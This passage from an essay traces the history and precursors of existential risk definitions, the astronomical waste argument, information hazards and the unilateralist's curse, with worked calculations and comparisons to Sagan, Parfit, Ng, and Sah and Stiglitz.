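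The 2013 paper also replaced the four classes with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. Bostrom defined the last three by whether and how humanity reaches technological maturity. They correspond roughly to the old crunches, shrieks and whimpers, but readers could now use the classification without first accepting that people ought to become posthuman. That must have made it easier to adopt outside transhumanist circles.

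Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, both then at FHI, made a more substantial change in 2015. They defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. If a totalitarian government took over the world and humanity had a 1% chance of ever getting rid of it, humanity's potential would, strictly speaking, survive, but nearly all of its expected value would be lost. The same approach led them to "existential hope", the possibility of an event that makes the future much better than expected.

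Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) returned to a simpler definition of existential risks, as risks that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. He estimated the total risk over the next hundred years at about one in six, the risk from artificial intelligence at one in ten, and all natural risks together at about one in ten thousand. The book did more to spread the concept than to develop it. Sandberg calls it the first book-length treatment of existential risk for a wide audience. That is true only if "existential risk" is meant in Bostrom's sense, since Rees had written a popular book about the dangers to civilization 17 years earlier.

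### Objections to the definition

According to Torres, "potential" has no neutral meaning. A transhumanist may think humanity would fulfil its potential by becoming posthuman, while an anarcho-primitivist may think it would do so by returning to hunting and gathering. No fact would settle their dispute. Bostrom had admitted part of this in 2002, when he wrote that nobody can tell which futures are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. Adding "desirable" to the definition in 2013 made the reliance on values explicit, though it did not remove the problem. This seems an adequate reply, since people with very different values should expect to disagree about which futures would be catastrophic.

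Torres also gives a harder counterexample, in which the first mind copied into a computer belongs to a religious extremist. Its copies multiply, become superintelligent and kill every human being, then colonize the galaxy and live happily from then on. By the 2002 definition, this is not an existential disaster, because intelligent life from Earth has survived and achieved a great deal.

The 2013 wording allows an answer. If the extremists' civilization is not worth having, humanity has lost its potential for *desirable* development, and the event was an existential catastrophe. If their civilization is worth having, the event was an appalling crime but not an existential catastrophe under the definition. Many people will find that hard to accept. Torres suggests specifying whose destruction counts, either the present population's or that of any future population "that we care about". That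 gives the intuitive verdict, but it relies on values just as much as Bostrom's definition does.

The word "permanently" in Bostrom's definition causes a separate difficulty. If civilization lay in ruins for a billion years and then recovered, the damage would not be permanent, so the definition would not count the disaster as existential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's version handles this case better because it depends on how much value the disaster destroys, not on whether the damage lasts forever.

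These disputes are good evidence that the subject did not require Bostrom's definition. Torres, Cotton-Barratt and Ord all started from his wording and proposed different alternatives. An author who had never read him would probably have written a definition even less like his.

### The arithmetic of astronomical waste

The astronomical waste argument is usually dated to 2003, when it appeared in the philosophy journal *Utilitas*, but the paper was online a year earlier. Walker (2002) announced it on 1 June 2002 in *Practical Cosmology Symposium*. It and a paper by Ćirković were the first two in an online symposium in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which Walker edited. Nine days later he invited readers to discuss the symposium's papers on the Extropians' list.

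Bostrom started from the fact that stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. An advanced civilization could use it to support people, or to run computers that simulate human minds. Bostrom assumed these minds would have lives as worthwhile as anyone else's. So for each year that humanity has not yet colonized the region of space around it, a vast number of people who might have lived do not.

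To estimate how many potential lives are lost through delay, Bostrom took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to contain about 10^13 stars. With technology that researchers had already outlined, each star might power 10^42 computer operations per second, or 10^55 in total. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17 operations per second, so that would be enough to run 10^38 minds at once. If each lives for a hundred years, a century's delay would lose 10^38 lives. Spread over the century's 3.2 billion or so seconds, the loss is roughly 3 × 10^28 lives per second, which Bostrom gives as about 10^29.

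He repeated the calculation for readers who doubt that a person could exist in a computer. If ten billion biological people could live around each star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 of them, and more than ten trillion lives would be lost for every second of delay.

Ćirković (2002), in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance*, used a different method and reached a much larger figure. He calculated how much energy the stars of the supercluster radiate in a century, and supposed that a civilization could use a tenth of it to run computers almost as cold as empty space. He converted this energy into bits of information and divided by an estimate of the information in a human being. Bostrom's paper reports the result as at least 10^46 lives per century, about a hundred million times Bostrom's own figure. Bostrom thought it a poor choice for a lower bound because it assumes that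 civilization could use energy in ways that no known technology comes close to achieving. The discrepancy hardly mattered for his argument, which required only that the numbers be huge.

### Why a small risk outweighs a long delay

Bostrom acknowledges that the argument so far seems to favour developing technology as fast as possible. He then reverses that conclusion by pointing out that an existential disaster, unlike delay, would lose all of these lives.

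Suppose that a colonized supercluster would produce value at a steady rate for T years, with a total value of V. Delaying colonization by d years then loses d/T of the total, or V × d/T. Reducing the probability of an existential disaster by Δp raises the expected value of the future by V × Δp. The gain and the loss are equal when

d = Δp × T.

Galaxies last for billions of years. If we assume one billion, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years in colonizing space. A longer lifespan justifies a longer delay, which is why Bostrom wrote "over 10 million years". The real figure is larger still, because a delay matters only if humanity survives. If the chance of survival is 50%, the break-even delay doubles to 20 million years. Conversely, avoiding a ten-year delay is worthwhile only if it adds less than about a millionth of a percentage point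 to the risk. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's first, second, third and fourth priority.

Because V drops out of the equation, the stars, the computers and the 10^29 lives per second don't affect whether speed or safety should come first. That depends only on how long the future would last. The huge numbers matter when comparing existential risk reduction with other uses of the money, such as preventing malaria.

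Bostrom made that second comparison explicitly in 2013, with far more modest assumptions. If one billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10^16 future lives. Reducing the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth 100 million lives.

### Sagan, Parfit and the missing step

Thirty years earlier, the astronomer Carl Sagan had done nearly the same calculation in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983). He assumed a constant population, lives of about a hundred years and a further ten million years for the species, which is typical of a successful one, and calculated that about 500 trillion people were yet to be born. By this measure, he wrote, extinction would be a million times worse than a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions. Bostrom used the same method, but his figure for an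 Earthbound future is 20 times as large because he assumed a future a hundred times as long with a fifth of the population.

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit made the point without the numbers at the end of the concluding chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greatest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the history of civilization so far may be only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

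Schell, Sagan and Parfit published similar arguments in three consecutive years. This looks like a clear case of several people reaching much the same idea at about the same time, presumably because they were all worried about nuclear weapons. Bostrom may also have reached part of it by himself. His 2002 paper has 104 references, which include *Dr. Strangelove* and Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* but not Sidgwick, Schell, Sagan or Parfit. But he had read Leslie and could have picked up the argument there or in conversation, so the omissions are only weak evidence that he thought of it independently.

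Sagan and Parfit compared one disaster with another. They didn't ask what humanity would lose by delaying its future, and their comparisons gave them no reason to see a later start as a loss. Ćirković did count delay as a loss, but he treated risk as one more reason to hurry. He wrote that civilizations that have not yet spread into space are more vulnerable, so his estimate of the loss from delay was too low because it left out risk. He warned that an "overly conservative approach" to colonizing space might already have lost a substantial fraction of everything humanity could have experienced.

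Bostrom put the loss from delay and the risk of disaster on the same scale and asked which matters more when they conflict, which none of the three had done. The comparison takes one line of algebra, but it reverses Ćirković's practical advice wherever going faster means taking more risk.

### Who else could have made the comparison

Ćirković had all the ingredients in 2002, but he is a poor test of what would have happened without Bostrom. In his paper he uses a concept from Bostrom's work on probability, cites Bostrom's paper on existential risks, and says that the manuscript "enormously benefited" from discussions with him. The two had also co-written a paper in 2000. FHI had not yet opened, so its absence would have made no difference to Ćirković, but without Bostrom he might not have been thinking about existential risk at all.

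Yew-Kwang Ng, an economist in Australia and a much more independent forerunner, had published *Should we be very cautious or extremely cautious on measures that may involve our destruction?* eleven years earlier (Ng, 1991). He considered decisions such as building nuclear power stations, which bring a gain now but may reduce humanity's chance of survival. He defined expected welfare as the sum over all future years of each year's total welfare multiplied by the probability that humanity survives until then. If that sum is infinite, no finite benefit could justify even the smallest additional risk of extinction, and people should be what he called extremely cautious.

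Ng argued that the sum is finite. A population growing at 1% a year would, after 20,000 years, need more matter for its bodies than exists within 20,000 light years, so growth has to stop even if people colonize space at the speed of light. He allowed that genetic engineering might one day make people capable of a million or a trillion times as much happiness, but this too would have a limit, since increasing that capacity would eventually require a bigger brain. He concluded that people should be "very cautious" about their survival without refusing every risk.

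This is very close to the 2003 paper. Ng considered the survival of the species, the resources of the universe and radically improved descendants, and he explicitly weighed present gains against the probability of extinction. But those gains were benefits to people alive now, and he did not ask how much humanity would lose by reaching its great future later. Bostrom's 2002 survey does not cite Ng's article. It is a good example of the unnoticed publications that Merton described, since the nearest thing to Bostrom's argument was in an economics journal for over a decade and nobody completed it.

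Transhumanists were unusually well placed to take the last step, because they personally stood to lose from delay. In the 2002 paper Bostrom had already asked whether a smooth transition to posthumanity that took eighty years would itself be an existential disaster, since nearly everyone then alive would miss it. He left the question open because it depended on a "profound axiological problem", meaning one about what has value. In his 2003 paper he returned to the question and argued that a total utilitarian, who counts the welfare of everyone who might ever live, should put safety first. Someone who cares only about people who exist, or who will exist anyway, has to balance safety against the chance that present people live long enough to benefit. This conflict would not have been pressing for Sagan and Parfit, who did not expect to live for billions of years.

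A second author might have made the comparison and reached a weaker conclusion. Ng assumed for simplicity that extinction has the same probability, r, every year, which gives humanity an expected future of 1/r years. A one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival is then worth a delay of 0.01/r years. Ng guessed that r might be about 0.01%, so on his assumptions that increase is worth 100 years of delay, compared with Bostrom's figure of ten million.

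Thorstad, who was working at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, objects to Bostrom's later calculations for a closely related reason. Reducing one risk saves little if other risks are likely to destroy humanity soon afterwards. Several prominent estimates put existential risk at 15–20% a century. At 20% in every century, the expected future is only about four centuries, and cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth four or five years of delay. Thorstad also points out that for humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk must fall to about two in a million per century, some hundred thousand times lower than those estimates. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on risk being high now and then falling to a very low level for an extremely long time. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. It may be true, but an author could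 work on the same problem without assuming it.

On Ng's assumptions, a twenty-year delay would be worth accepting for one percentage point of safety, but it would not be if the risk stayed at 20% a century. Ng came close to comparing delay with extinction in 1991, and many people were writing about space colonization and dangerous technology by 2002, so another author would probably have made the comparison within ten or twenty years. That author might well have been an economist who made the answer depend on the future level of risk and never proposed that reducing existential risk should be the first, second, third and fourth priority.

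## Information hazards

Bostrom's paper on information hazards is the earliest of the five that he wrote after FHI opened, so the institute could have contributed to it. The worry behind the paper was much older. Physicists were trying to keep dangerous results out of print in 1939, and by 2007 American biologists had an official term for research that others could easily misuse. Bostrom added a name that covers dangerous information in any field and a long list of its types.

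### What the paper sorts

Most people think knowledge is good, but they accept many exceptions. Courts keep some facts from juries, drug trials hide who is taking the placebo, and novelists withhold the ending. Bostrom puts these cases in one broad category. He leaves out false information because how it does harm is mostly obvious.

His main division is by how the harm comes about. Five of the six groups have everyday examples:

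| Source of the harm | One type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaries | Enemy hazard | A burglar learns where you keep your money and when you will be home |
| Damage to markets and social norms | Information asymmetry hazard | Only the seller knows whether a used car is a bad one, so buyers won't pay enough for a good one |
| Irrationality and error | Biasing hazard | A good score in a trivia quiz makes a conceited person more conceited |
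| Loss of something valuable in itself | Spoiler hazard | A relative hints at the result of a match you were saving for the evening |
| Information technology | Information system hazard | A badly designed email program sends your reply to everyone in your address book |

The sixth group, development hazards, covers progress that gives new powers to people, whoever they are. Bostrom's main example is nuclear physics, but he also includes medical advances that save infants and so might lead to overpopulation.

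Bostrom also classified information hazards by how the information travels. In a data hazard, the danger comes from specific details, such as a weapon's blueprint. In an idea hazard, the general idea is enough to cause harm because a capable person can work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which of many published ideas is the most dangerous. Attention hazards are probably the most useful category in the paper because they explain how repeating public information can do harm. Bostrom applied the concept to his own field and acknowledged that thinking about existential risk might do more harm than good.

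Many of the types already had names and literatures elsewhere. The used-car example comes from the economist George Akerlof (1970), and Bostrom took another from work on "information cascades" by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992). In his example, hundreds of fans driving to a music festival reach a junction where vandals have wrecked the signs. Each driver has a dim memory of the route that is right two times in three. Once one road has a lead of two cars, everyone behind does best to follow, whatever they remember. The odds that the leading road is correct are then 2 × 2, or four to one, so there is a one in five chance that almost everybody gets lost. (Bostrom gives one in nine, which is only the chance that the first two drivers both go wrong.) In thick fog, nobody could see the cars ahead and about two-thirds of the fans would arrive, so the drivers would be better off as a group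 knowing less.

The paper contains no rule for deciding when to withhold information. Bostrom says he has not tried to work out how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. He calls the policy implications "beyond the scope of this paper" and hopes to address some of them in a companion paper. He lists possible responses, and the first is to do nothing, because the benefits of information may far outweigh the harms. Where the danger comes from partial information, publishing more may remove it. He also warns that secrecy has often served the people who control the secrets.

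Bostrom ends with two possible attitudes, without choosing between them. Universities could give up their blanket enthusiasm for truth and let outsiders help decide which research to promote or impede. Or they could defend free inquiry without exceptions. He points out that perhaps the best argument for the second policy itself rests on an information hazard, since every convenient exception might weaken a fragile norm of honesty. This is clever, but it would give little help to an editor deciding whether to publish a worrying manuscript.

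### Nuclear secrets

Editors and scientists had faced that decision long before. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later assigned a patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After the discovery of fission, he asked physicists in America and France to stop publishing on the subject. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway in the spring of 1939, and that one refusal was enough to defeat the plan, the sort of problem now called the unilateralist's curse. In 1940, two years before the Manhattan Project began, American physicists organised a committee that persuaded journals to hold back sensitive papers.

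In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from Western journals, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so. Bostrom makes the general point, without this example, that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable. He does mention Szilard, as evidence that physicists could have foreseen the danger of their work by 1933.

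Congress turned the wartime habit into law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which broad classes of information about nuclear weapons are secret from the moment anyone thinks of them, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 the government used this doctrine to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had put together largely from public sources and interviews. A judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar material. No higher court ever ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional.

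The dispute centered on the government's fear of what a reader could learn from scattered public facts once somebody had collected them. Bostrom would later call this danger, or something close to it, an attention hazard. The lawyers and physicists involved understood the problem without a general term for it.

### Mousepox and dual-use research

In 2001, Australian scientists trying to control mice by making them infertile reported that they had accidentally made a mouse virus far more lethal, even to vaccinated animals. Critics thought the journal should not have published a result that might help someone make a human virus more lethal. Defenders replied that people preparing for an attack with such a virus needed to know about the result. Later that year, two other researchers, Müllbacher and Lobigs, argued that the result was predictable from earlier publications. If so, suppressing one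 paper would have achieved little.

Bostrom discussed the case in his 2002 paper on existential risks. He was most worried by how quickly the work had appeared in the open literature, and he found it hard to see how anyone could contain information from open biotechnology research, however dangerous it was. So he was thinking about the most serious kind of information hazard at least three years before FHI opened, though he wasn't yet treating it as one type among many.

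Biologists were building institutions for the same problem. In 2004 the US National Research Council published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, from a committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink. It discussed the mousepox paper, listed seven classes of experiment that deserved review, and recommended a national advisory board. The committee preferred to rely on scientists and journals rather than government censors to decide what to publish. The government created the board, which in 2007 proposed defining "dual use research of concern" as, roughly, life sciences research whose results others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment.

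That was two years before Bostrom's draft, and in biology the official term already served most of the same purpose. It came with a threshold for concern and a procedure, which Bostrom's term lacked. In December 2011, soon after his paper appeared, the board advised two journals to leave out details of experiments on bird flu. It reversed this advice the following March, and both journals published in full. The board used its own vocabulary in this dispute, the most prominent of its kind for a decade.

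But the official term applies only to research. A think tank's report that gathers published weaknesses in a country's defences would be an attention hazard even if it involved no experiments. The official definition also didn't cover computer science. Bostrom's term was useful mainly for cases like these, which the official term left out, and for people who worried about several technologies at once.

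### The 2009 draft and the banned post

People who write about technology for the public were also familiar with the idea that some truths are better not spread. When the website Edge asked the computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis for a dangerous idea, he declined to share his worst ones. Hillis (2006), in *The idea that we should all share our most dangerous ideas*, distinguished false ideas that do harm from true ones that people should not spread. His description of the second kind is very close to the definition Bostrom gave three years later, though Hillis did not name the concept.

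Members of LessWrong, the forum founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, had similar concerns. In April 2007, Yudkowsky warned that learning about cognitive biases can hurt people by giving them new excuses to dismiss arguments they dislike. Bostrom makes the same point in his paper, under "biasing hazard", and cites Yudkowsky for it. Yudkowsky's post is now on LessWrong, but it first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that, according to Sandberg, FHI had helped to start five months earlier. It is hard to say whether an idea like that came from the forum or the institute, because the same people read and wrote for both.

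The forum's best-known quarrel over dangerous ideas began in July 2010, when a user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligent machine might punish people who had known it could exist and had not done enough to help create it. Anyone who read the argument would supposedly become a target. Roko meant this as a reason not to build such a machine. LessWrong's *Roko's Basilisk* recounts that Yudkowsky replied angrily, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. Most users who discussed the argument rejected it, but the ban made it famous, and by 2014 *Slate* had written about it.

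Bostrom's concept predates this episode. The Internet Archive saved a copy of his draft on 22 December 2009, seven months before Roko's post, with the same name and definition as the 2011 paper. A forum wiki entry created in June 2012 credits the term to that paper, and LessWrong still states on its current page on the subject that Bostrom coined it in 2011, which would put the quarrel first. The term was already spreading by the time of Roko's post. Cannon (2010), in *Information Hazards of the Gods*, a blog post dated 18 January, responded to a *New Scientist* article on the subject and remarked that the idea was thousands of years old. A commenter used "information hazard" for email that arrives at a bad moment, in a LessWrong argument that began earlier in July 2010 about whether to avoid facts that might make one a bigot.

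In his angry reply, as LessWrong reproduces it, Yudkowsky wrote of a "genuinely dangerous thought" and didn't use Bostrom's term, though he did in later accounts of the affair. In September 2010 another member wrote about "memetic hazards" in video games. Members of the forum evidently had the concern in 2010 but no settled word for it.

The draft even describes the structure of Roko's argument. Bostrom observes that a blackmailer has no power over a victim who doesn't know about the threat, so the harm comes from learning of it. He also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress a discussion often backfire, citing a dull memoir by a British spy that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. The draft was online by July 2010, so LessWrong's moderators could have read this advice at the time.

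### From a list to a working term

For some years the term spread mainly among people who already followed Bostrom's work. In February 2020, Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards* said that many effective altruists and members of the rationalist community knew the concept, but it also aimed to correct misunderstandings. Conjecture, an AI company, published an internal "infohazard" policy in July 2022.

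The same month, Yudkowsky objected to using "infohazard" for knowledge that endangers everybody, and wanted to keep it for knowledge that harms the person who has it. Others on the forum began calling the first kind "exfohazards". Bostrom's definition covers both, and this breadth is a weakness in practice, because someone who hears that a document is an infohazard can't tell whether reading it will upset them or help a terrorist.

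*Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, published by Lewis and colleagues in *Risk Analysis* in 2019, gave biosecurity researchers more practical guidance. Four of its five authors, including Sandberg, came from FHI. The paper returned to mousepox and bird flu and argued that existing safeguards, designed largely to control dangerous materials, were poorly suited to controlling information. It recommended looking for hazards before an experiment begins, comparing how much the result would help well-meaning and malicious people, and choosing a form of disclosure that favours the well-meaning. This comes closer to a rule than anything in Bostrom's paper, and the 2019 paper is arguably the companion he had promised, though other people wrote it eight years later. Sandberg says FHI staff also advised other organisations on their information hazard policies.

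In AI, the term has also acquired a narrower meaning. A widely cited DeepMind survey of the risks of language models (Weidinger et al., 2021) uses "information hazards" as one of its six headings, largely for models that leak or correctly infer private information. Bostrom's definition includes these privacy harms, but they are far less severe than doomsday viruses.

The biosecurity sense was in use at a leading journal by 2025. That October, *Science* published a study by Wittmann and colleagues, several of them at Microsoft, on weaknesses in the software that companies use to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The researchers deposited the sensitive data with an independent organisation that vets anyone who requests it, and Microsoft described this as a way to manage an information hazard. American officials have continued to use other terms. An executive order of May 2025 restricted "dangerous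 gain-of-function research" and told agencies to revise or replace their policy on dual use research of concern.

### How much of this needed Bostrom or FHI

The idea that spreading true information can cause harm did not depend on the Future of Humanity Institute or its philosophers. Some physicists tried to keep fission results unpublished in 1939, Congress restricted the sharing of nuclear information in 1946, and biologists debated whether a study that made mousepox more lethal should have been published in 2001.

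Bostrom's draft, written at FHI, contains the earliest known dated use of the term in this sense. The term's absence would probably have mattered little. "Dangerous knowledge" and "memetic hazard" were already in circulation, and science fiction had used "basilisk" for images that harm the viewer since David Langford's story *BLIT* in 1988. LessWrong users needed a word like this after July 2010 and would almost certainly have settled on one within a year or two.

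The typology is the part least likely to have appeared without Bostrom. Few other people would have put Akerlof's used cars, Stalin's doctors and a football result in one classification, and a philosopher looking for a permanent job would have had little reason to try. FHI may well have helped, since Bostrom thanks twelve people for comments and discussions, including his colleagues Armstrong, Roache and Sandberg. But later writers have mostly used only the definition and two or three of the types. The earlier formula for counterfactual credit gives little credit for a contribution that few people use, even if nobody else would have made it.

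FHI's strongest claim is to have spread the concept in biosecurity, where its staff wrote the paper that turned it into advice. But without FHI, American biologists would still have had their official term and their advisory board. AI researchers had no equivalent in 2009. A general term let them draw on the biologists' experience before they had rules of their own, and it has probably made the most difference in AI.

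## The unilateralist's curse

A group can keep a dangerous result secret only if everyone who knows it stays silent, as Szilard learned when one laboratory in Paris published in 1939. Bostrom and colleagues argued that such situations tend to go wrong even when everyone means well. Their examples include journalists deciding whether to publish a leak and countries deciding whether to cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the air. They also cite Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

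The unilateralist's curse is the easiest of the five concepts to check for precursors because part of it is a formula, which two economists had published by 1985.

### One optimist is enough

Suppose that n agents can each take an action that affects everyone. They all want it to happen only if its true value, V*, is positive, but none of them knows V*. Each agent's estimate is V* plus a random error, independent of everyone else's, and each acts if their own estimate is positive. If the action is in fact harmful, let p be the chance that a given agent mistakes it for a good one. The chance that nobody makes this mistake is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one agent goes ahead is

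1 − (1 − p)^n.

For example, let V* be −1 and let the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. An agent acts wrongly if their error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. With five agents, the chance that at least one of them acts is 58%, and with twenty it is 97%. (Bostrom and colleagues write that it passes 50% with just four agents, but the exact figure is 49.9%.)

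The agents in this model are unselfish and unbiased, each as likely to overestimate an action's value as to underestimate it. But the highest estimate decides whether the action is taken. With five agents, the highest estimate is on average 1.16 above the true value, which is enough to make an action worth −1 look slightly worthwhile.

The same thing happens in reverse when any one agent can block an action. The agent with the most pessimistic estimate then decides the outcome, and good proposals fail too often. In Norse myth, the goddess of the underworld agreed to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him, and a single giantess refused. A veto in the United Nations Security Council works the same way.

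### Three ways of holding back

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people acting for the common good in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, or to block others alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways to do this.

One remedy is for the agents to share their evidence and reasoning, which may lead them to agree. But they may not know who the others are, and sometimes they can't discuss the question without releasing the information they are worried about.

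The second way requires no communication. An agent's decision makes a difference only if nobody else acts, so each agent should ask how good the action is likely to be, given that everyone else has decided against it. Suppose that V* comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The best policy is then to act only on an estimate above 0.54 if there are two agents, and above 1 if there are four. With four agents, this policy reduces the chance that someone takes an action worth −1 from 50% to 9%, and the chance that someone takes an action worth +1 from nearly 100% to 94%. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could do such calculations in most real cases.

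The third way is to follow a rule about who decides, whatever each person privately believes. The paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule would help, such as letting the tallest person decide. More realistically, people could defer to existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote or, if that isn't possible, imagine how one would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and they kept to this until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines the following February.

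The differences between these rules are large. On the assumptions of the earlier example, five agents would do as follows:

| Rule | Chance that a harmful action (−1) goes ahead | Chance that a good action (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own estimate | 58% | over 99.9% |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All pool their estimates and use the average | 1% | 99% |
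| All five must approve | 0.01% | 42% |

A vote is nearly as good as sharing everything, but somebody has to decide who gets to vote. If two of the three people able to act are in favour and millions of those affected are against, a vote among the three seems unfair. It may also be biased, because people who thought the action was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to take it. Bostrom and colleagues raise both problems but don't resolve them.

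### The winner's curse

The name and the structure come from auction theory, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge. When several people bid for something of uncertain value, the one with the highest estimate usually wins, and so tends to pay too much. Economists call this the winner's curse. A sensible bidder allows for it by bidding less, and the second way of applying the principle of conformity is modelled on this adjustment. Bostrom and colleagues note the difference that a bidder wants a bargain, whereas the unilateralist wants what is best for everyone. The works they cite on the winner's curse include papers from 1984 and 1988, so economists had known for a generation about the danger of relying on the most optimistic estimate.

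Economists had also tested whether people allow for the winner's curse. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reproduces average bids from an experiment by Holt and Sherman (1994). In a version designed to produce the curse, participants bid 3.78, when fully rational bidders would have bid about 3.00. In a version where the same error leads people to bid too little, they bid 0.74 instead of about 1.00. In a third, where the error should make no difference, they bid 2.03, close to the predicted 2.00. The participants were evidently failing to consider what another person's choice implied about the item's value, rather than just being keen to buy. The naive agents in Bostrom and colleagues' model make the same mistake.

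### Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchies

The closest precursor comes from a different part of economics. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) studied how an economy's organisation affects the mistakes it makes. They compared a "polyarchy", in which a project goes ahead if any one unit approves it, with a "hierarchy", in which every unit must approve. They published the article under the same title in the *American Economic Review* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986).

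If each of two units approves a project with probability p, the polyarchy accepts it with probability p(2 − p), or 1 − (1 − p)^2, and the hierarchy accepts it with probability p^2. With the error rates from the earlier example, the polyarchy accepts 29% of projects worth −1 and 97% of those worth +1, while the hierarchy accepts 3% and 71%.

Sah and Stiglitz, in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), gave a general formula for the chance that at least one of m independent units, each a hierarchy with n layers, accepts a project. If each layer approves with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p^n)^m. With a single layer this becomes 1 − (1 − p)^m, the formula for the unilateralist's curse. They also pointed out that as the number of units grows, the chance of accepting any project, good or bad, approaches one. Bostrom and colleagues proved the same result for harmful actions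 in a footnote to their working paper.

The 1984 paper even has a section in which each unit makes a noisy estimate and approves projects above a cut-off. Apart from the symbols, it is the same model:

| | Bostrom and colleagues | Sah and Stiglitz |
|---|---|---|
| True value | V* | x |
| Estimate | V* + d | x + θ |
| Cut-off for acting | T (zero for a naive agent) | R |
| Chance that one agent approves | 1 − F(T − V*) | 1 − L(R − x) |
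| Chance that at least one approves | 1 − (1 − p)^N | 1 − (1 − p)^m |

F and L are the chances that an error falls below a given size.

Sah and Stiglitz had also worked out parts of the remedy. In the 1984 paper, they found that units in a polyarchy should use a stricter cut-off than units in a hierarchy, at least in a simple case with good and bad projects. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) calculated how many members of a committee should have to approve a project. A simple majority is best if members are as likely to reject a good project as to approve a bad one, and a project chosen at random is worth nothing on average. The table of rules for five agents is an example.

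Neither the 2013 working paper nor the 2016 article cites any of this work. Bostrom and colleagues most likely hadn't come across it, since they openly acknowledged the winner's curse and Condorcet's eighteenth-century theorem on the accuracy of juries.

The altruistic setting was only partly new. In the 1984 model each firm pursues its own profit, and Sah and Stiglitz showed that independent firms may therefore choose cut-offs that are not best for the economy as a whole. By 1988 they were describing committees whose members have the same objectives but different judgments, as in the model of the curse. Armstrong's 2012 technical report for FHI did add the result that if identical agents share a goal and all use the common strategy that is best for the group, none of them can improve the outcome by departing from it alone.

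The larger change was in who was meant to use the result. Sah and Stiglitz compared organisations, and their results would help someone who could choose between a committee and a hierarchy. Bostrom and colleagues asked what someone without that choice ought to do, such as a virologist who makes an alarming discovery but can't reorganise the world's laboratories. Their examples showed that this question arises far outside business. They contributed the moral question, proposed answers to it, and the name.

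### Whether acting alone has usually been good

The obvious objection is that humanity owes a great deal to people who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues concede that if everyone had always followed their principle, it is "not at all clear" that history would have gone better. They were franker in their 2013 draft, where they wrote that the principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church, and called this "embarrassing" for their argument. The published article omits Galileo but keeps the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have disapproved.

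The draft gave two replies. One was that people in the past may have been far too deferential, and the curse helpfully pushed them the other way. The other was that humanity may have been lucky, since the pursuit of science and invention was in effect one enormous gamble that happened to turn out well. These replies lead to different advice. If humanity was lucky, people should adopt the principle now. But if the curse offset excessive deference, and some of that deference remains, lifting the curse could make things worse.

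The article keeps only the reply about deference. It adds that science now rewards originality, so scientists may no longer have much bias against acting alone. This is plausible for scientists, but much less so for soldiers or civil servants, who can still lose their careers for acting alone.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, argues this point. Dissenters still face penalties from imprisonment to loss of funding, and the post concludes that a general principle of conformity would only slow progress further. Its examples of admirable unilateralists include Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis. Tubman and Schindler are poor counterexamples, because the model covers only people who share the same goals, and they did not share those of slaveholders and Nazis. Semmelweis is a better one, because he shared a goal with the fellow doctors he wanted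 to wash their hands.

Sah and Stiglitz's work offers a more exact answer than either side gave. Imagine that two people review a project and disagree. If such projects are worth doing on average, one approval should be enough, and if not, both reviewers should have to approve. Suppose that a fraction α of projects are good and bring a gain g, while the rest bring a loss l. If p₁ and p₂ are the chances that a reviewer approves a good and a bad project, one approval is the better rule when

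α g p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − α) l p₂(1 − p₂).

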